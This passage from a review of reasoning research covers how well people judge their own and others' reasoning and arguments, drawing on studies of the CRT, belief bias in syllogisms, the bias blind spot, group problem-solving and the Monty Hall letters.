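Even if De Neys is right that people notice something when they answer wrongly, the signal is weak. Mata argues that people who realized they were wrong should report low confidence, not just lower confidence than usual. In his fourth study, average confidence was 6.27 for wrong answers to tricky problems and 7.05 for right answers to the easy versions. The difference fits De Neys's claim, but both averages are well above the middle of the scale. Mata cites other studies in which people who answered wrongly were on average 85% or 91.5% confident.

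### Arguments people have not yet made

People can also feel sure they have good reasons for an opinion before they have tried to state them. In *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, Fisher and Keil asked American online workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they could justify their position on each of 20 controversial topics, such as marijuana legalization and capital punishment. The workers spent less than six seconds on each rating, so they probably had no time to rehearse their arguments. They then wrote the best argument they could on four of the topics and rated themselves again.

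Their average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72. People could have become too modest after a difficult task, rather than too generous before it, so Fisher and Keil asked other online workers to rate 36 of the arguments. These judges gave the arguments an average of 3.31, compared with the 4.03 their writers gave them after writing. Writing had made people more realistic, but they still rated their arguments higher than the judges did.

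People who cared more about the topics gave themselves higher ratings, but the judges did not rate their arguments significantly higher. Fisher and Keil then tried several ways to make people judge themselves more accurately. The last column gives the correlation between the first ratings and how much people cared.

| Task | People | Rating before writing | Rating after writing | Correlation with caring |
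|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for one's own position | 95 | 4.40 | 3.72 | .45 |
| Same, with other online workers as the stated audience | 85 | 4.08 | 3.35 | .42 |
| List pros and cons | 54 | 3.78 | 2.86 | .42 |
| Describe a time when intuition failed or careful reasoning worked, then argue for one's own position | 47 | 4.36 | 3.76 | .63 |
| Argue for the opposing position | 68 | 3.78 | 3.06 | .15 |
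| Argue for the opposing position, then for one's own | 53 | 4.20 | 3.47 | .16 |

Ratings fell after writing in every version. Arguing for the other side did not reliably lower people's first ratings, but it greatly weakened the link between those ratings and how much people cared about the topic. The link between caring and the ratings given after writing also looked weaker, but that change was not statistically significant. Considering counterarguments therefore seems to correct for strong feelings about a topic without removing the general overestimation.

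The result may depend on the topic. Fisher and Keil discuss research by Fernbach and colleagues on more technical policies, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. In that research, people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how a policy worked, but not after giving reasons for supporting or opposing it. Fisher and Keil suggest that people overestimate their arguments mainly on familiar issues, where they have heard many opinions and may mistake hearing them for having a good case of their own.

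## How well do people judge other people's reasoning ability?

People who get a tricky reasoning problem wrong tend to believe that most other people got it right. Their own answer seems obvious to them, so they expect others to have found it too. People who solve the problem are usually more realistic, because they have often noticed the tempting wrong answer and can guess that many others gave it. Yet when psychologists ask about bias in general, people tend to say that others are more prone to it than they are.

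Some researchers ask people to mark other people's answers. Others ask them to estimate how well others did, without showing them any answers.

### Grading classmates' tests

Kruger and Dunning had students mark each other's tests in an experiment on English grammar. First, 84 Cornell students took a 20-question test. For each question, they decided whether to keep the underlined part of a sentence or replace it with one of four rewordings.

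Four to six weeks later, the 17 lowest scorers and the 19 highest scorers came back. Each read five classmates' tests and estimated how many questions each classmate had answered correctly. The five tests had the same average and spread as the whole class, and the researchers told the graders so.

The correlation between a grader's marks and the true scores averaged .37 for the low scorers and .66 for the high scorers. The low scorers' marks were off by about 3.5 points per test, and the high scorers' by about 1.8. A correlation across five tests is a rough measure of any one grader's accuracy, but both differences were statistically significant.

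The dual burden also applies to judging other people's work, because a grader who doesn't have the answers has to rely on what she knows. The low scorers had got 9.2 questions right on average, and the high scorers 16.4. If each grader had compared her classmates' answers with her own, a typical low scorer's answer key would have had about 11 errors, and a typical high scorer's about four.

The graders then looked at their own tests again and re-estimated their scores and ranks. The high scorers had originally placed their scores at the 70th percentile, but they were actually at the 89th. After grading, they ranked themselves higher but did not change their estimates of how many questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning attribute this to false consensus, which fits these results better than the LSAT results because these students had estimated their own scores almost exactly (at 16.9).

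Grading other people's tests did not help the low scorers judge themselves more accurately. Their scores were at the 10th percentile, but they had estimated the 61st, and if anything they ranked themselves slightly higher after grading. They could have ranked themselves more accurately without noticing any of their own mistakes. They believed they had got about 12.9 questions right, and the tests they graded averaged about 13.3, so if they had graded accurately, they would have seen that even their estimated score was no better than average.

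In Kruger and Dunning's two logic experiments, students judged only themselves, so the claim that poor reasoners also misjudge other people's logic is an inference. It is plausible for the card problems, because the untrained low scorers approved most of their own wrong answers and would presumably have approved the same choices on a classmate's test. But the results of the grammar-grading task may not carry over to logic. Grammar consists largely of conventions that a person has either learned or not, whereas someone who has never learned a logical rule can sometimes work out that an answer must be wrong.

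### Guessing how many others solved the problem

In the first of seven studies by Mata and colleagues, 86 students at Indiana University answered the three CRT problems and then estimated how well they and other students had done. The researchers analyzed data from the 74 students who gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong answer to every problem.

| Problems solved | Students | Believed own score | Believed score of most others | Believed share of others who solved all three | Believed own percentile |
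|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 2.31 | 2.43 | 74.5% | 68 |
| 1 | 18 | 2.06 | 1.78 | 46.3% | 67 |
| 2 | 13 | 2.62 | 1.77 | 46.7% | 72 |
| 3 | 14 | 2.93 | 1.64 | 37.7% | 88 |

Only 18.9% of the students solved all three problems, and the average student solved 1.16. Students at every score level overrated the others, by 56 percentage points among those with no right answers and by 19 among those with three.

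Most of the improvement comes with the first right answer. Students who solved just one problem gave an estimate 28 points lower than those who solved none, perhaps because seeing through one trick made them suspect that the test had many more.

The researchers then showed the problems again and asked what most other students had answered. On each problem, at least 96% of the students with no right answers guessed that most others had given the same tempting wrong answer as they had. Most of the students with three right answers also guessed that most others had given the tempting answer (62% to 86%, depending on the problem).

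Even these students were too optimistic, estimating that between 52% and 59% of the others had solved each problem, when the true average across the three was about 39%. Frederick's respondents who solved the bat-and-ball problem made the same mistake.

The students with no right answers believed that most others had scored about the same as they had, and when the researchers asked for a direct comparison, they said they had done about as well as other students. Because they had done worse than average, they still overplaced themselves by roughly one problem on Moore and Healy's measure, (2.31 − 2.43) − (0 − 1.16) ≈ 1.0.

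However, these students also placed themselves at the 68th percentile, which is hard to reconcile with having done about as well as everyone else. Mata and colleagues suggest that people struggle to turn an impression of their performance into a percentile. This must be especially difficult for someone who thinks three quarters of the class tied with full marks.

### Base rates and syllogisms

The same researchers found a similar pattern with two other kinds of problem. In one study, 46 students in Lisbon answered base-rate problems like the one about the accountants and painters. In four tricky problems, the numbers and the description pointed to different answers, and the researchers counted the answer that followed the numbers as right. In four easy problems, both pointed to the same answer.

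In another study, 74 students in Lisbon judged four syllogisms whose conclusions were either believable but invalid or valid but unbelievable. They had to assume the premises were true and accept a conclusion only if it followed. Of the seven studies, this one comes closest to testing how people judge other people's formal logic, although the students estimated how well others had done rather than grading others' answers.

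The table shows the share of students who solved every problem of each kind, and other students' estimates of that share. For both kinds of base-rate problem, the last two columns group students by their results on the tricky ones.

| Problems | True share | Guess by students with none right | Guess by students with all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 19% | 75% | 38% |
| Base rates, tricky | 13% | 60% | 37% |
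| Base rates, easy | 87% | 64% | 81% |
| Syllogisms | 43% | 75% | 56% |

The students with none right guessed between 60% and 75% in every row. They overrated others on the tricky problems and underrated them on the easy ones, apparently because they couldn't tell which problems were tricky. A high opinion of other people would explain only the overrating. The students who followed the numbers could tell, and their guess more than doubled from the tricky problems to the easy ones. But there were only seven of them, including one who had missed a problem.

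Errors in judging other people were smallest on the syllogisms. The 32 students who judged all four correctly believed, on average, that most others had got 2.63 right, close to the true average of 2.70. Mata and colleagues note that the instructions may have warned everyone to set their beliefs aside. Such a warning would help more people solve the problems and give those who did a reason to expect that others had too.

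Some of these 32 students did think that others had been misled. Students who guessed that most others had answered all four syllogisms correctly rated themselves 0.13 on average, on a scale from −3 (much worse than others) to +3 (much better). Those who guessed that most others had missed all four rated themselves 1.13 on average. All of them had perfect scores, so the difference must come from what they believed about other people.

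### Showing people the answer they missed

People who miss a problem may differ in many ways from those who solve it, so these comparisons can't show that missing the right answer causes people to overrate others. Mata and colleagues therefore tried to change people's answers, or their knowledge of the answers, to see whether their view of others changed too.

Sixty-five American online workers solved a version of the bat-and-ball problem about a TV and a DVD, which cost $110 together, and then estimated what percentage of people get it right. They then saw the problem again with the crucial words underlined and could change their answer. The ten people who switched from the tempting $10 to the correct $5 lowered their average estimate from 77% to 47.5%. Among the 23 people who gave the tempting answer both times, the estimate stayed at about 85%.

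The people who switched had just discovered their own mistake and may have wanted to believe it was common. To test this, the researchers recruited 142 people in Lisbon. Most of them worked on the CRT problems, estimated how well people generally do on them, and then saw either the right answers or the tempting ones, each with an explanation. They then estimated again. The table shows the share of people they believed could solve all three problems. The true share in this study was 21%.

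| Problems solved | Answers shown | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 70% | 35% |
| 0 | Tempting | 66% | 74% |
| 3 | Right | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | Tempting | 25% | 22% |

Only the people who were shown right answers they had missed changed their estimates substantially. Another 30 participants, who read the problems but did not have to answer them, also lowered their estimates after seeing the right answers. Because they had given no wrong answers to excuse, embarrassment is unlikely to explain the result.

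In this study, however, the researchers had called the right answers "the solutions" and the tempting ones "possible answers", and had explained the right ones at greater length. They corrected both faults in a final study with 80 online workers, where everyone saw "possible solutions" with explanations of equal length. People who had missed every problem and then saw the right answers lowered their estimate of other people's scores from 2.29 to 1.14 and of their own score from 2.57 to 1.00. Their confidence fell by half. People who had solved every problem and then saw the tempting answers hardly changed their view of themselves. The result is consistent, but only seven people had missed every problem and then seen the right answers.

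These participants could recognize a better answer than their own, which Kruger and Dunning's low scorers apparently could not do when they graded grammar tests. Differences between the two tasks could explain this. CRT answers are easy to check, but checking grammar requires knowing the rule. The CRT participants also saw one proposed answer to each problem, with an explanation, while the graders saw five classmates' answers, some right and some wrong, without explanations. People who can't solve a problem may therefore still recognize someone else's good reasoning if the answer is easy to check and the steps are shown.

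### Who assumes that others agree

False consensus can make either good or poor performers overrate other people, depending on the task. Kruger and Dunning used it to explain why high scorers on the grammar test overrated others. On tricky problems, it mostly affects the people who get them wrong. In a study with 75 students in Lisbon, everyone who had missed all three CRT problems guessed that most others had given the same wrong answers.

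The difference probably arises because solving a tricky problem gives people a clue to the mistakes others might make, while answering a grammar question does not. Without that clue, people may rely on their own knowledge. Mata and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Nickerson, Baddeley and Freeman, in which people thought others were more likely to know the answer to a general-knowledge question if they knew it themselves, or thought they did.

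*Predicting others' knowledge*, however, proposes that people use whatever cues are available and give more weight to the useful ones, so they do not have to start from their own answer. On this account, someone who gets a problem wrong might still judge others well if she knew something about how they had approached it.

Mata and Almeida (2014), in *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking*, asked 81 American online workers to guess how other people had answered four problems, two of which were tricky. Each problem came with a short description of the person who had answered it. Emily, for instance, was described as usually following her gut feelings, and John as having taken quite some time to think. Other descriptions covered whether the person was busy with another task or had reconsidered a first answer. After guessing the person's answer, the workers solved the problem themselves.

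The workers who solved both tricky problems used the descriptions. They guessed 77% of the time that a careful thinker had found the right answer, and 73% of the time that a hasty one had given the tempting answer. The workers who missed both problems never guessed that a careful thinker had found the right answer, because they didn't know what it was.

A second experiment avoided this difficulty by asking 50 other workers only whether each person had answered correctly. All four problems were tricky. The table shows how often the workers with the lowest and highest scores predicted a correct answer.

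| Worker's own result | Prediction for a careful thinker | Prediction for a hasty thinker |
|---|---|---|
| No problems right | 79% | 75% |
| All four right | 91% | 32% |

The workers who had missed every problem expected nearly everyone to succeed, regardless of how the person had approached the problem. A third experiment suggests that the problems seemed easy to them, so they had little reason to doubt a quick answer. In that experiment, another 50 workers rated how much time someone would need to answer each problem correctly, from 1 (very little) to 9 (a considerable amount). Those who solved both tricky problems gave them an average of 3.9, compared with 1.9 for easy versions. Those who missed both gave the tricky problems an average of 3.1, compared with 2.6 for easy versions.

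These differences may depend more on the problem than on the person, so someone who judges others well on one problem may judge them badly on the next. In the first experiment, 32 workers solved one tricky problem and missed the other. Their guesses matched what the description suggested 75% of the time on the problem they had solved, but only 38% on the one they had missed. The same comparison among 15 workers in the second experiment found a difference in the same direction for hasty thinkers, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

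The experiments do not show that the solvers' guesses were accurate, because Mata and Almeida counted a guess as good if it fitted earlier findings about what helps people reason and did not compare it with a real person's answer. Speed could be a misleading clue, because many people who solve such problems get the right answer at their first attempt. A judge who assumes that a quick answer is careless would underrate those people.

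### The bias blind spot

In 2002, Emily Pronin and her colleagues described the opposite error, the bias blind spot, which is people's tendency to see biases much more in others than in themselves. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary entry *bias blind spot*, their participants rated themselves as less subject to biases than other people. In another study, the researchers explained to participants who had rated themselves as better than average how bias can unconsciously distort such ratings, but 63% still insisted that their self-assessments were accurate and objective.

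Any one of these people could be right, since some people are less biased than others, but the members of a group can't all be less biased than the group's average.

In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich extended the finding to classic reasoning errors, such as those in the Linda problem. People again thought others were more likely than they were to make these errors. This blind spot was at least as large in people with higher cognitive ability as in everyone else, and people without it were no better at avoiding the errors.

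These results are compatible with those of Mata and colleagues, whose poorest reasoners thought that nearly everyone had reasoned well, because the researchers asked different questions. To ask people how prone they are to a bias, researchers have to describe it, which points out the mistake. People can easily imagine others making that mistake, but they don't remember making it themselves, because their own errors seemed right at the time. When they then try to solve a real problem, nobody points out the mistake, so they give the tempting answer, think it is correct, and assume that others gave it too.

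The same person could therefore believe both that other people are more biased than she is and that most of them solved the bat-and-ball problem. The seven studies by Mata and colleagues did not measure the bias blind spot, so they don't test this explanation directly. But the explanation fits their finding that people sharply lowered their opinion of others after seeing the answers they themselves had missed. Some of the blind spot may also come from how people understand the question, since someone who has to rate both herself and others may assume that the researcher expects two different ratings.

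Thinking that others are biased could be useful if it makes people check others' answers more carefully. *Reasoning about others' reasoning* (Mata, Fiedler and colleagues, 2013) tested this in three studies. Participants examined answers to reasoning problems. The researchers sometimes told them that the answers came from other people and sometimes presented the same answers without a source.

People with a bias blind spot detected more errors, and solved more problems themselves, when they believed the answers came from someone else. They seem to have thought more carefully about those answers, and the improvement carried over to later, unrelated problems. People without a blind spot tended to do worse when they believed the answers came from others. The researchers could not assign people a blind spot at random, so another difference between the two groups may explain the result. If the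 blind spot itself is responsible, a mistaken belief about other people in general can help someone judge a particular answer correctly.

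## How well do people judge an argument that someone else has made?

People often accept a bad argument because they agree with its conclusion. They are much harder to fool when an argument contradicts an answer they have worked out correctly. In experiments with short logic and arithmetic problems, hardly anyone gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument. Of the people with a wrong answer, 39% to 49% gave it up after reading a good argument.

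Someone judging an argument can make two kinds of mistake. They can accept an invalid argument or a wrong answer (false acceptance), or reject a valid argument or a right answer (false rejection).

### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) set the pattern for later tests of belief bias. The researchers asked students in Plymouth whether conclusions followed logically from short passages. The premises in one passage were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive.

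If no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive. That conclusion is valid but hard to believe. Everybody knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this does not follow from the premises, because both could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world.

The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument in three experiments.

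| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the passage. In the third, the instructions said twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed, but students still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Misunderstanding the task is therefore unlikely to explain most of the bias.

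Most of the students also explained their verdicts or thought aloud. They correctly accepted valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions 79% of the time when they mentioned both premises, compared with 31% when they did not. They wrongly accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 70% of the time when they mentioned both premises and 77% when they did not. One possible reason for this smaller difference is that the premises don't contradict a believable conclusion, so a reader who compares the two finds nothing wrong. However, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the students' explanations may partly be rationalizations.

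The students did not rate their confidence, so these results show that they made errors but not that they were overconfident. Shynkaruk and Thompson did measure confidence in their experiments, and found that believable conclusions made people more confident but no more accurate.

### Discrimination and leniency

A student who accepts too many believable conclusions may be unable to tell which ones follow, or may be too ready to say yes. Signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no judgements, separates these possibilities. It assumes that each argument seems more or less strong to the student, who accepts any argument that seems stronger than some threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid ones seem stronger than some valid ones.

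Let H be the acceptance rate for valid arguments and F the acceptance rate for invalid ones. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

leniency: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If d′ is 0, the judge can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The judge is lenient if c is negative and strict if c is positive.

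For the believable conclusions in the third experiment, z(91%) is 1.34 and z(67%) is 0.44. So d′ = 1.34 − 0.44 = 0.90, and c = −½ × (1.34 + 0.44) = −0.89. The same calculation for all three experiments gives these results.

| Experiment | d′, believable | d′, unbelievable | c, believable | c, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.30 | −1.41 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.43 | −0.75 | 0.41 |
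| 3 | 0.90 | 1.63 | −0.89 | 0.74 |

In every experiment, students accepted arguments more readily when the conclusion was believable. They also seem to have been better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they disbelieved the conclusion. Many psychologists explained this by saying that people examine an argument more carefully when they dislike its conclusion.

### Does belief affect only leniency?

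Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that belief in a conclusion does not change how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Earlier researchers had usually measured this ability by subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones, which can mislead. Suppose a judge's true d′ is 1. With a very lenient threshold, she might accept 98% of valid arguments and 84% of invalid ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. With a neutral threshold, she would accept 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. Her ability is the same in both cases, but subtraction makes her look much better when she is less lenient.

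Using d′ avoids this mistake but assumes that valid arguments vary in apparent strength as much as invalid ones do. If valid arguments vary more, d′ will be too low for a lenient judge and too high for a strict one. That could produce the differences in the table. In the second experiment, for instance, all four acceptance rates would fit a single level of ability if valid arguments varied about twice as much as invalid ones.

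To avoid relying on this assumption, Dube's group also asked people how confident they were in each verdict. Counting only the most confident acceptances shows how people would judge with a strict threshold, and adding less confident ones shows how they would judge with a more lenient one. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reports that when Dube's group plotted acceptance rates for valid arguments against those for invalid ones, the results for believable and unbelievable conclusions followed the same curve. People were equally able to tell valid arguments from invalid ones in both cases, but they used different thresholds for accepting them.

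*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives the rates from one of these experiments. People accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable, and 68% of valid and 32% of invalid arguments when they were unbelievable. The values of d′ are similar, at 0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.94 for unbelievable ones, but c changes from −0.68 to 0. The researchers used the confidence ratings to draw curves, so this analysis does not show whether people were surer than they should have been.

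Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that belief bias is more than a change in leniency. They reanalyzed the new data along with older results and argued that the curve becomes a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most studies. They also found that an earlier model, in which belief can affect reasoning itself, fitted the old data significantly better and the new data somewhat better. They considered the new data consistent with the idea that people fall back on their beliefs when a conclusion is possible but not certain. The invalid arguments in these experiments leave their conclusions possible, so belief would matter most for those arguments.

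Trippas and colleagues later combined 22 studies with 993 participants. Believability had no general effect on how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, which supports Dube's group, but it did seem to affect some people, depending on their reasoning ability. They also found no consistent sign that valid and invalid arguments vary by different amounts, so d′ is a reasonable measure, and unequal variation is a doubtful explanation for the differences in the 1983 data. Those differences could also be due to chance, since each student in the first two experiments judged only four arguments.

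*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports experiments in which people saw two syllogisms together and had to say which was valid. Being lenient toward both could not help them choose, and belief bias disappeared. However, when people could view only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. Belief therefore seems to affect mainly how readily people accept an argument, but under some conditions it also affects how well they examine it.

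"Leniency" may be a slightly misleading name. Trippas and colleagues point out that the standard model can't distinguish a judge who lowers her threshold for believable conclusions from one who finds those conclusions better supported. The second judge might think she is applying the same standard to every argument.

People make more mistakes when belief and logic conflict. In the experiment that Rotello and Heit describe, people judged arguments correctly 77% of the time when the conclusion's believability favored the right answer and about 54% of the time when it favored the wrong one. Rotello and Heit show algebraically that this gap equals the difference between the overall acceptance rates for believable and unbelievable conclusions.

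Expectations about how many conclusions are valid can have a similar effect, even when people have no beliefs about the subject. In another of the 2010 experiments, researchers told one group that 85% of the conclusions were valid and another that only 15% were. Both groups judged the same abstract problems, half of which had valid conclusions. According to Rotello and Heit's figures, the acceptance rate was about 30 percentage points higher in the group that expected mostly valid conclusions.

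### One's own argument in disguise

People may also judge an argument less critically because they made it themselves. Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. The researchers also misled them about which answer they had given to that problem, so that the argument appeared to contradict their answer.

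Some participants noticed that the argument presented as someone else's was one they had written shortly before. Among those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected it. They were more likely to reject an argument for a wrong answer than one for a right answer, so they were not just dismissing whatever seemed to come from somebody else.

People may accept their own arguments partly because their answers felt right. In this experiment, participants could judge their own arguments without that feeling, and they often saw that the arguments were poor. But they also thought they had given a different answer, which gave them a reason to look for faults, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of authorship and disagreement. Excluding the participants who noticed the trick may also have affected the percentages, because people who remember their arguments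 may have thought about them more carefully.

Rejecting one's own argument shows inconsistency, but the rejection rates say nothing about how sure people were of either judgement.

### Reading one argument against one's answer

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) provides some of the most encouraging evidence about how well people judge others' arguments. In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved the three CRT problems. After each one, they read an argument an earlier participant had given for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

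Students who had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched to it in 18 of 40 cases, while those who had a right answer and read an argument for the wrong one switched in none of 35 cases. The students read printed arguments that contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess", so they could not simply have followed a confident tone.

The researchers then gave 215 people online a problem about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

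The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

Only 19 people gave the right answer with a correct explanation, and none changed their minds after reading an argument for the usual wrong answer. Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason, 65 (39%) switched after reading the argument for the right one. All but three of those 65 could then explain the right answer correctly, so they had not just deferred to another participant.

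Trouche and colleagues also checked whether the wording alone had persuaded people. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" correct. They showed people the same arguments, although the argument for "yes" no longer worked. Only one of the 26 people with the right answer was persuaded by it. In another check, the researchers used arguments picked at random from those that participants had written, and 41 of 83 people (49%) switched from the wrong answer to the right one.

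False rejection was still common in these results. In each version, more than half of the people who read a good argument against their wrong answer kept that answer. The experiments also provide little evidence about how undecided people judge arguments, because everyone had already committed to an answer. People who had solved the problem had an obvious advantage in spotting a bad argument.

People were very confident in their wrong answers. In the study with 215 people, those who gave the usual wrong answer rated their confidence at 75% of the maximum on average, compared with 85% for those who gave the right answer. The most common rating among those who gave the wrong answer was the top of the scale, which meant they were as confident in it as in the things they were most confident about. Yet the more confident half of them were no less likely than the less confident half to recognize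 a better answer and change their minds (42% against 36%).

The ratings measured how sure people were of their own answers before they read the argument. Many were too sure, but the ratings did not measure how sure they were that the argument was wrong.

### Discussing a problem in a group

A group discussion lets people ask questions and hear replies. Moshman and Geil found in 1998 that 70% to 80% of people gave the textbook answer to Wason's card task after discussing it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of those working alone.

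Trouche and colleagues gave the problem about Linda to students in Neuchâtel, first individually and then in groups of three to five that had to agree on an answer. Among the 87 students whose results they analyzed, 22% solved it alone and 63% belonged to groups that solved it. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had found the right answer before the discussion, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of those groups, a single member convinced everyone else.

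In four of the 11 groups, someone with a wrong answer had been more confident than anyone with the right one, but the group still settled on the right answer. Three other groups found the right answer even though every member had started with the usual wrong one.

The analysis leaves out one more group in which a member had found the right answer. The group's members understood the logic but rejected the answer because they disputed a premise, arguing that some people, such as widowers, may be neither clearly married nor clearly unmarried.

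A group can agree on an answer without everyone understanding it, because somebody had to give way. To test understanding, Trouche and colleagues gave each student two new problems afterwards. One had the same structure as the original, and the correct answer to the other was "cannot be determined". Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both. The others may have accepted a good argument without understanding it well enough to use it again.

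The researchers repeated the experiment with 151 French ten-year-olds and problems suited to their age. In one problem, a girl's favorite book is 33rd from the left on her shelf and 44th from the right. She has 76 books, not 77, because adding the two numbers counts the favorite twice. On this problem and another about how long birds take to circle a mountain, 15 groups had at least one member with the right answer, and 14 of them adopted it. In 12 of those 15 groups, someone with a wrong answer had been at least as sure as anyone with the right one, and 11 of those 12 still adopted the right answer.

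The result was different for a third problem, in which children had to work out how much a stamp collector makes if he buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He pays €140 and receives €160, so he makes €20, but the tempting answer is €10. Only 8 of the 13 groups in which a member had the right answer adopted it, and confident children with a wrong answer often prevailed.

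The children who solved the stamp problem had good reasons for their answer, but Trouche and colleagues suggest that they couldn't explain what was wrong with the other answer. It seems natural to argue that the collector gained €10, lost it by buying the stamp back for €10 more than he had sold it for, and then gained €10 again. A child can add up the payments correctly and still not know how to rebut that argument.

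### When the most confident speaker wins

Other studies have found that confidence matters more than correctness. In a 1997 study reviewed by Trouche and colleagues, Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong.

Aramovich and Larson reached a similar conclusion in 2013. In their groups, people with right answers were more confident on average, but during discussion confidence influenced which answers people preferred, whether or not those answers were right. They also found that someone who is the only one with the right answer, but is unsure of it, may not speak up, in which case the others have no chance to judge the argument.

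Trouche and colleagues think multiple-choice questions partly explain these findings. Some people pick the right option by luck, so they have low confidence and no argument to offer. Counting them as people who knew the answer makes right answers look less persuasive than they are. In their own experiments, Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as right only if its explanation was also right, or used questions that few people could answer by guessing.

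They also deliberately chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter, so their results show what people can do under favorable conditions. In an ordinary discussion, a listener may be unable to check what a speaker says and have little to go on except the speaker's manner.

### The Monty Hall letters

In 1990, the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's question about a game show in the American magazine *Parade*. One of three doors has a car behind it, and the other two have goats. A contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining one. Vos Savant said that the contestant should switch, because switching wins two times out of three.

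She was right, provided that the host always opens a door with a goat that the contestant didn't pick, choosing at random if there are two. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. The probability that he would open door 3 depends on where the car is:

- If the car is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, so the probability is 1/2.
- If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, so the probability is 1.
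- If it is behind door 3, he can't open it, so the probability is 0.

Each door had a 1/3 probability of hiding the car. The overall probability that the host opens door 3 is therefore 1/3 × (1/2 + 1 + 0) = 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is (1 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

Vos Savant estimated that she received about 10,000 letters, and she reported that 92% of those from the general public and 65% of those from universities disagreed with her. The usual objection was that two doors remained, so each must have an even chance.

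These percentages don't show what readers in general believed, because people who think a columnist has made a mistake have more reason to write. The question as printed also didn't say that the host must reveal a goat. If he had opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, the chances would be even. But vos Savant said very few letters raised this point.

Many of the letters were scornful, which suggests that the writers felt sure. But nobody asked them to rate their confidence, so the letters are evidence of error and do not measure overconfidence. Vos Savant defended her answer in further columns and invited school classes to try the game. Many classes reported that switching won about two thirds of the time.

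### Recognizing fallacies in everyday arguments

Validity alone is a poor test of most arguments outside the laboratory, which are neither syllogisms nor puzzles. "I can hear barking, so there are probably dogs around" is a reasonable argument, even though its premise could be true and its conclusion false. A circular argument, which only restates its conclusion, is valid but gives nobody a reason to accept that conclusion.

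Berkle, Schmitt and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies*, tested 323 students of teaching or business economics. The students read short arguments, judged whether each one was sound reasoning and briefly explained why. Some of the arguments contained one of four flaws:

- A formal fallacy has an invalid structure. For example, someone might argue that because confident learners tend to choose difficult tasks, learners without confidence must choose easier ones. In fact, both groups might choose difficult tasks.
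- An overgeneralization relies on too few cases.
- An irrelevant argument offers premises that have no bearing on the main point.
- A circular argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

Berkle and colleagues found that students used one ability to recognize formal fallacies and overgeneralizations, and a distinct ability to recognize irrelevant and circular arguments. They had expected a difference because irrelevant and circular arguments can be logically valid, so they may seem sound at first. They found no sign that recognizing fallacies in one's own subject is a separate ability from recognizing them elsewhere.

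In a study that Berkle and colleagues review, about a quarter of university students could not correctly recall what an argument claimed immediately after rating how far they agreed with it. In another, of first-semester psychology students, 44% of judgements of arguments were intuitive, and only 12% involved considering whether the reasons were relevant and sufficient. Other studies in the review found that people accept fallacious arguments more readily when they agree with the conclusion, even if they don't feel strongly about it.

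Berkle and colleagues did not ask the students how confident they were, so a missed fallacy in this test shows error, not overconfidence.

### Why people do well in some studies and badly in others

Part of the difference lies in whether the judge already agrees with the argument's conclusion. Belief bias leads people to accept bad arguments for things they already believe. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, the results that look good come from arguments against the judge's own answer. Some of the Paris students read an argument for the answer they had given, and only one of them changed her mind. Some of these students had presumably given a wrong answer and read a bad argument for it.

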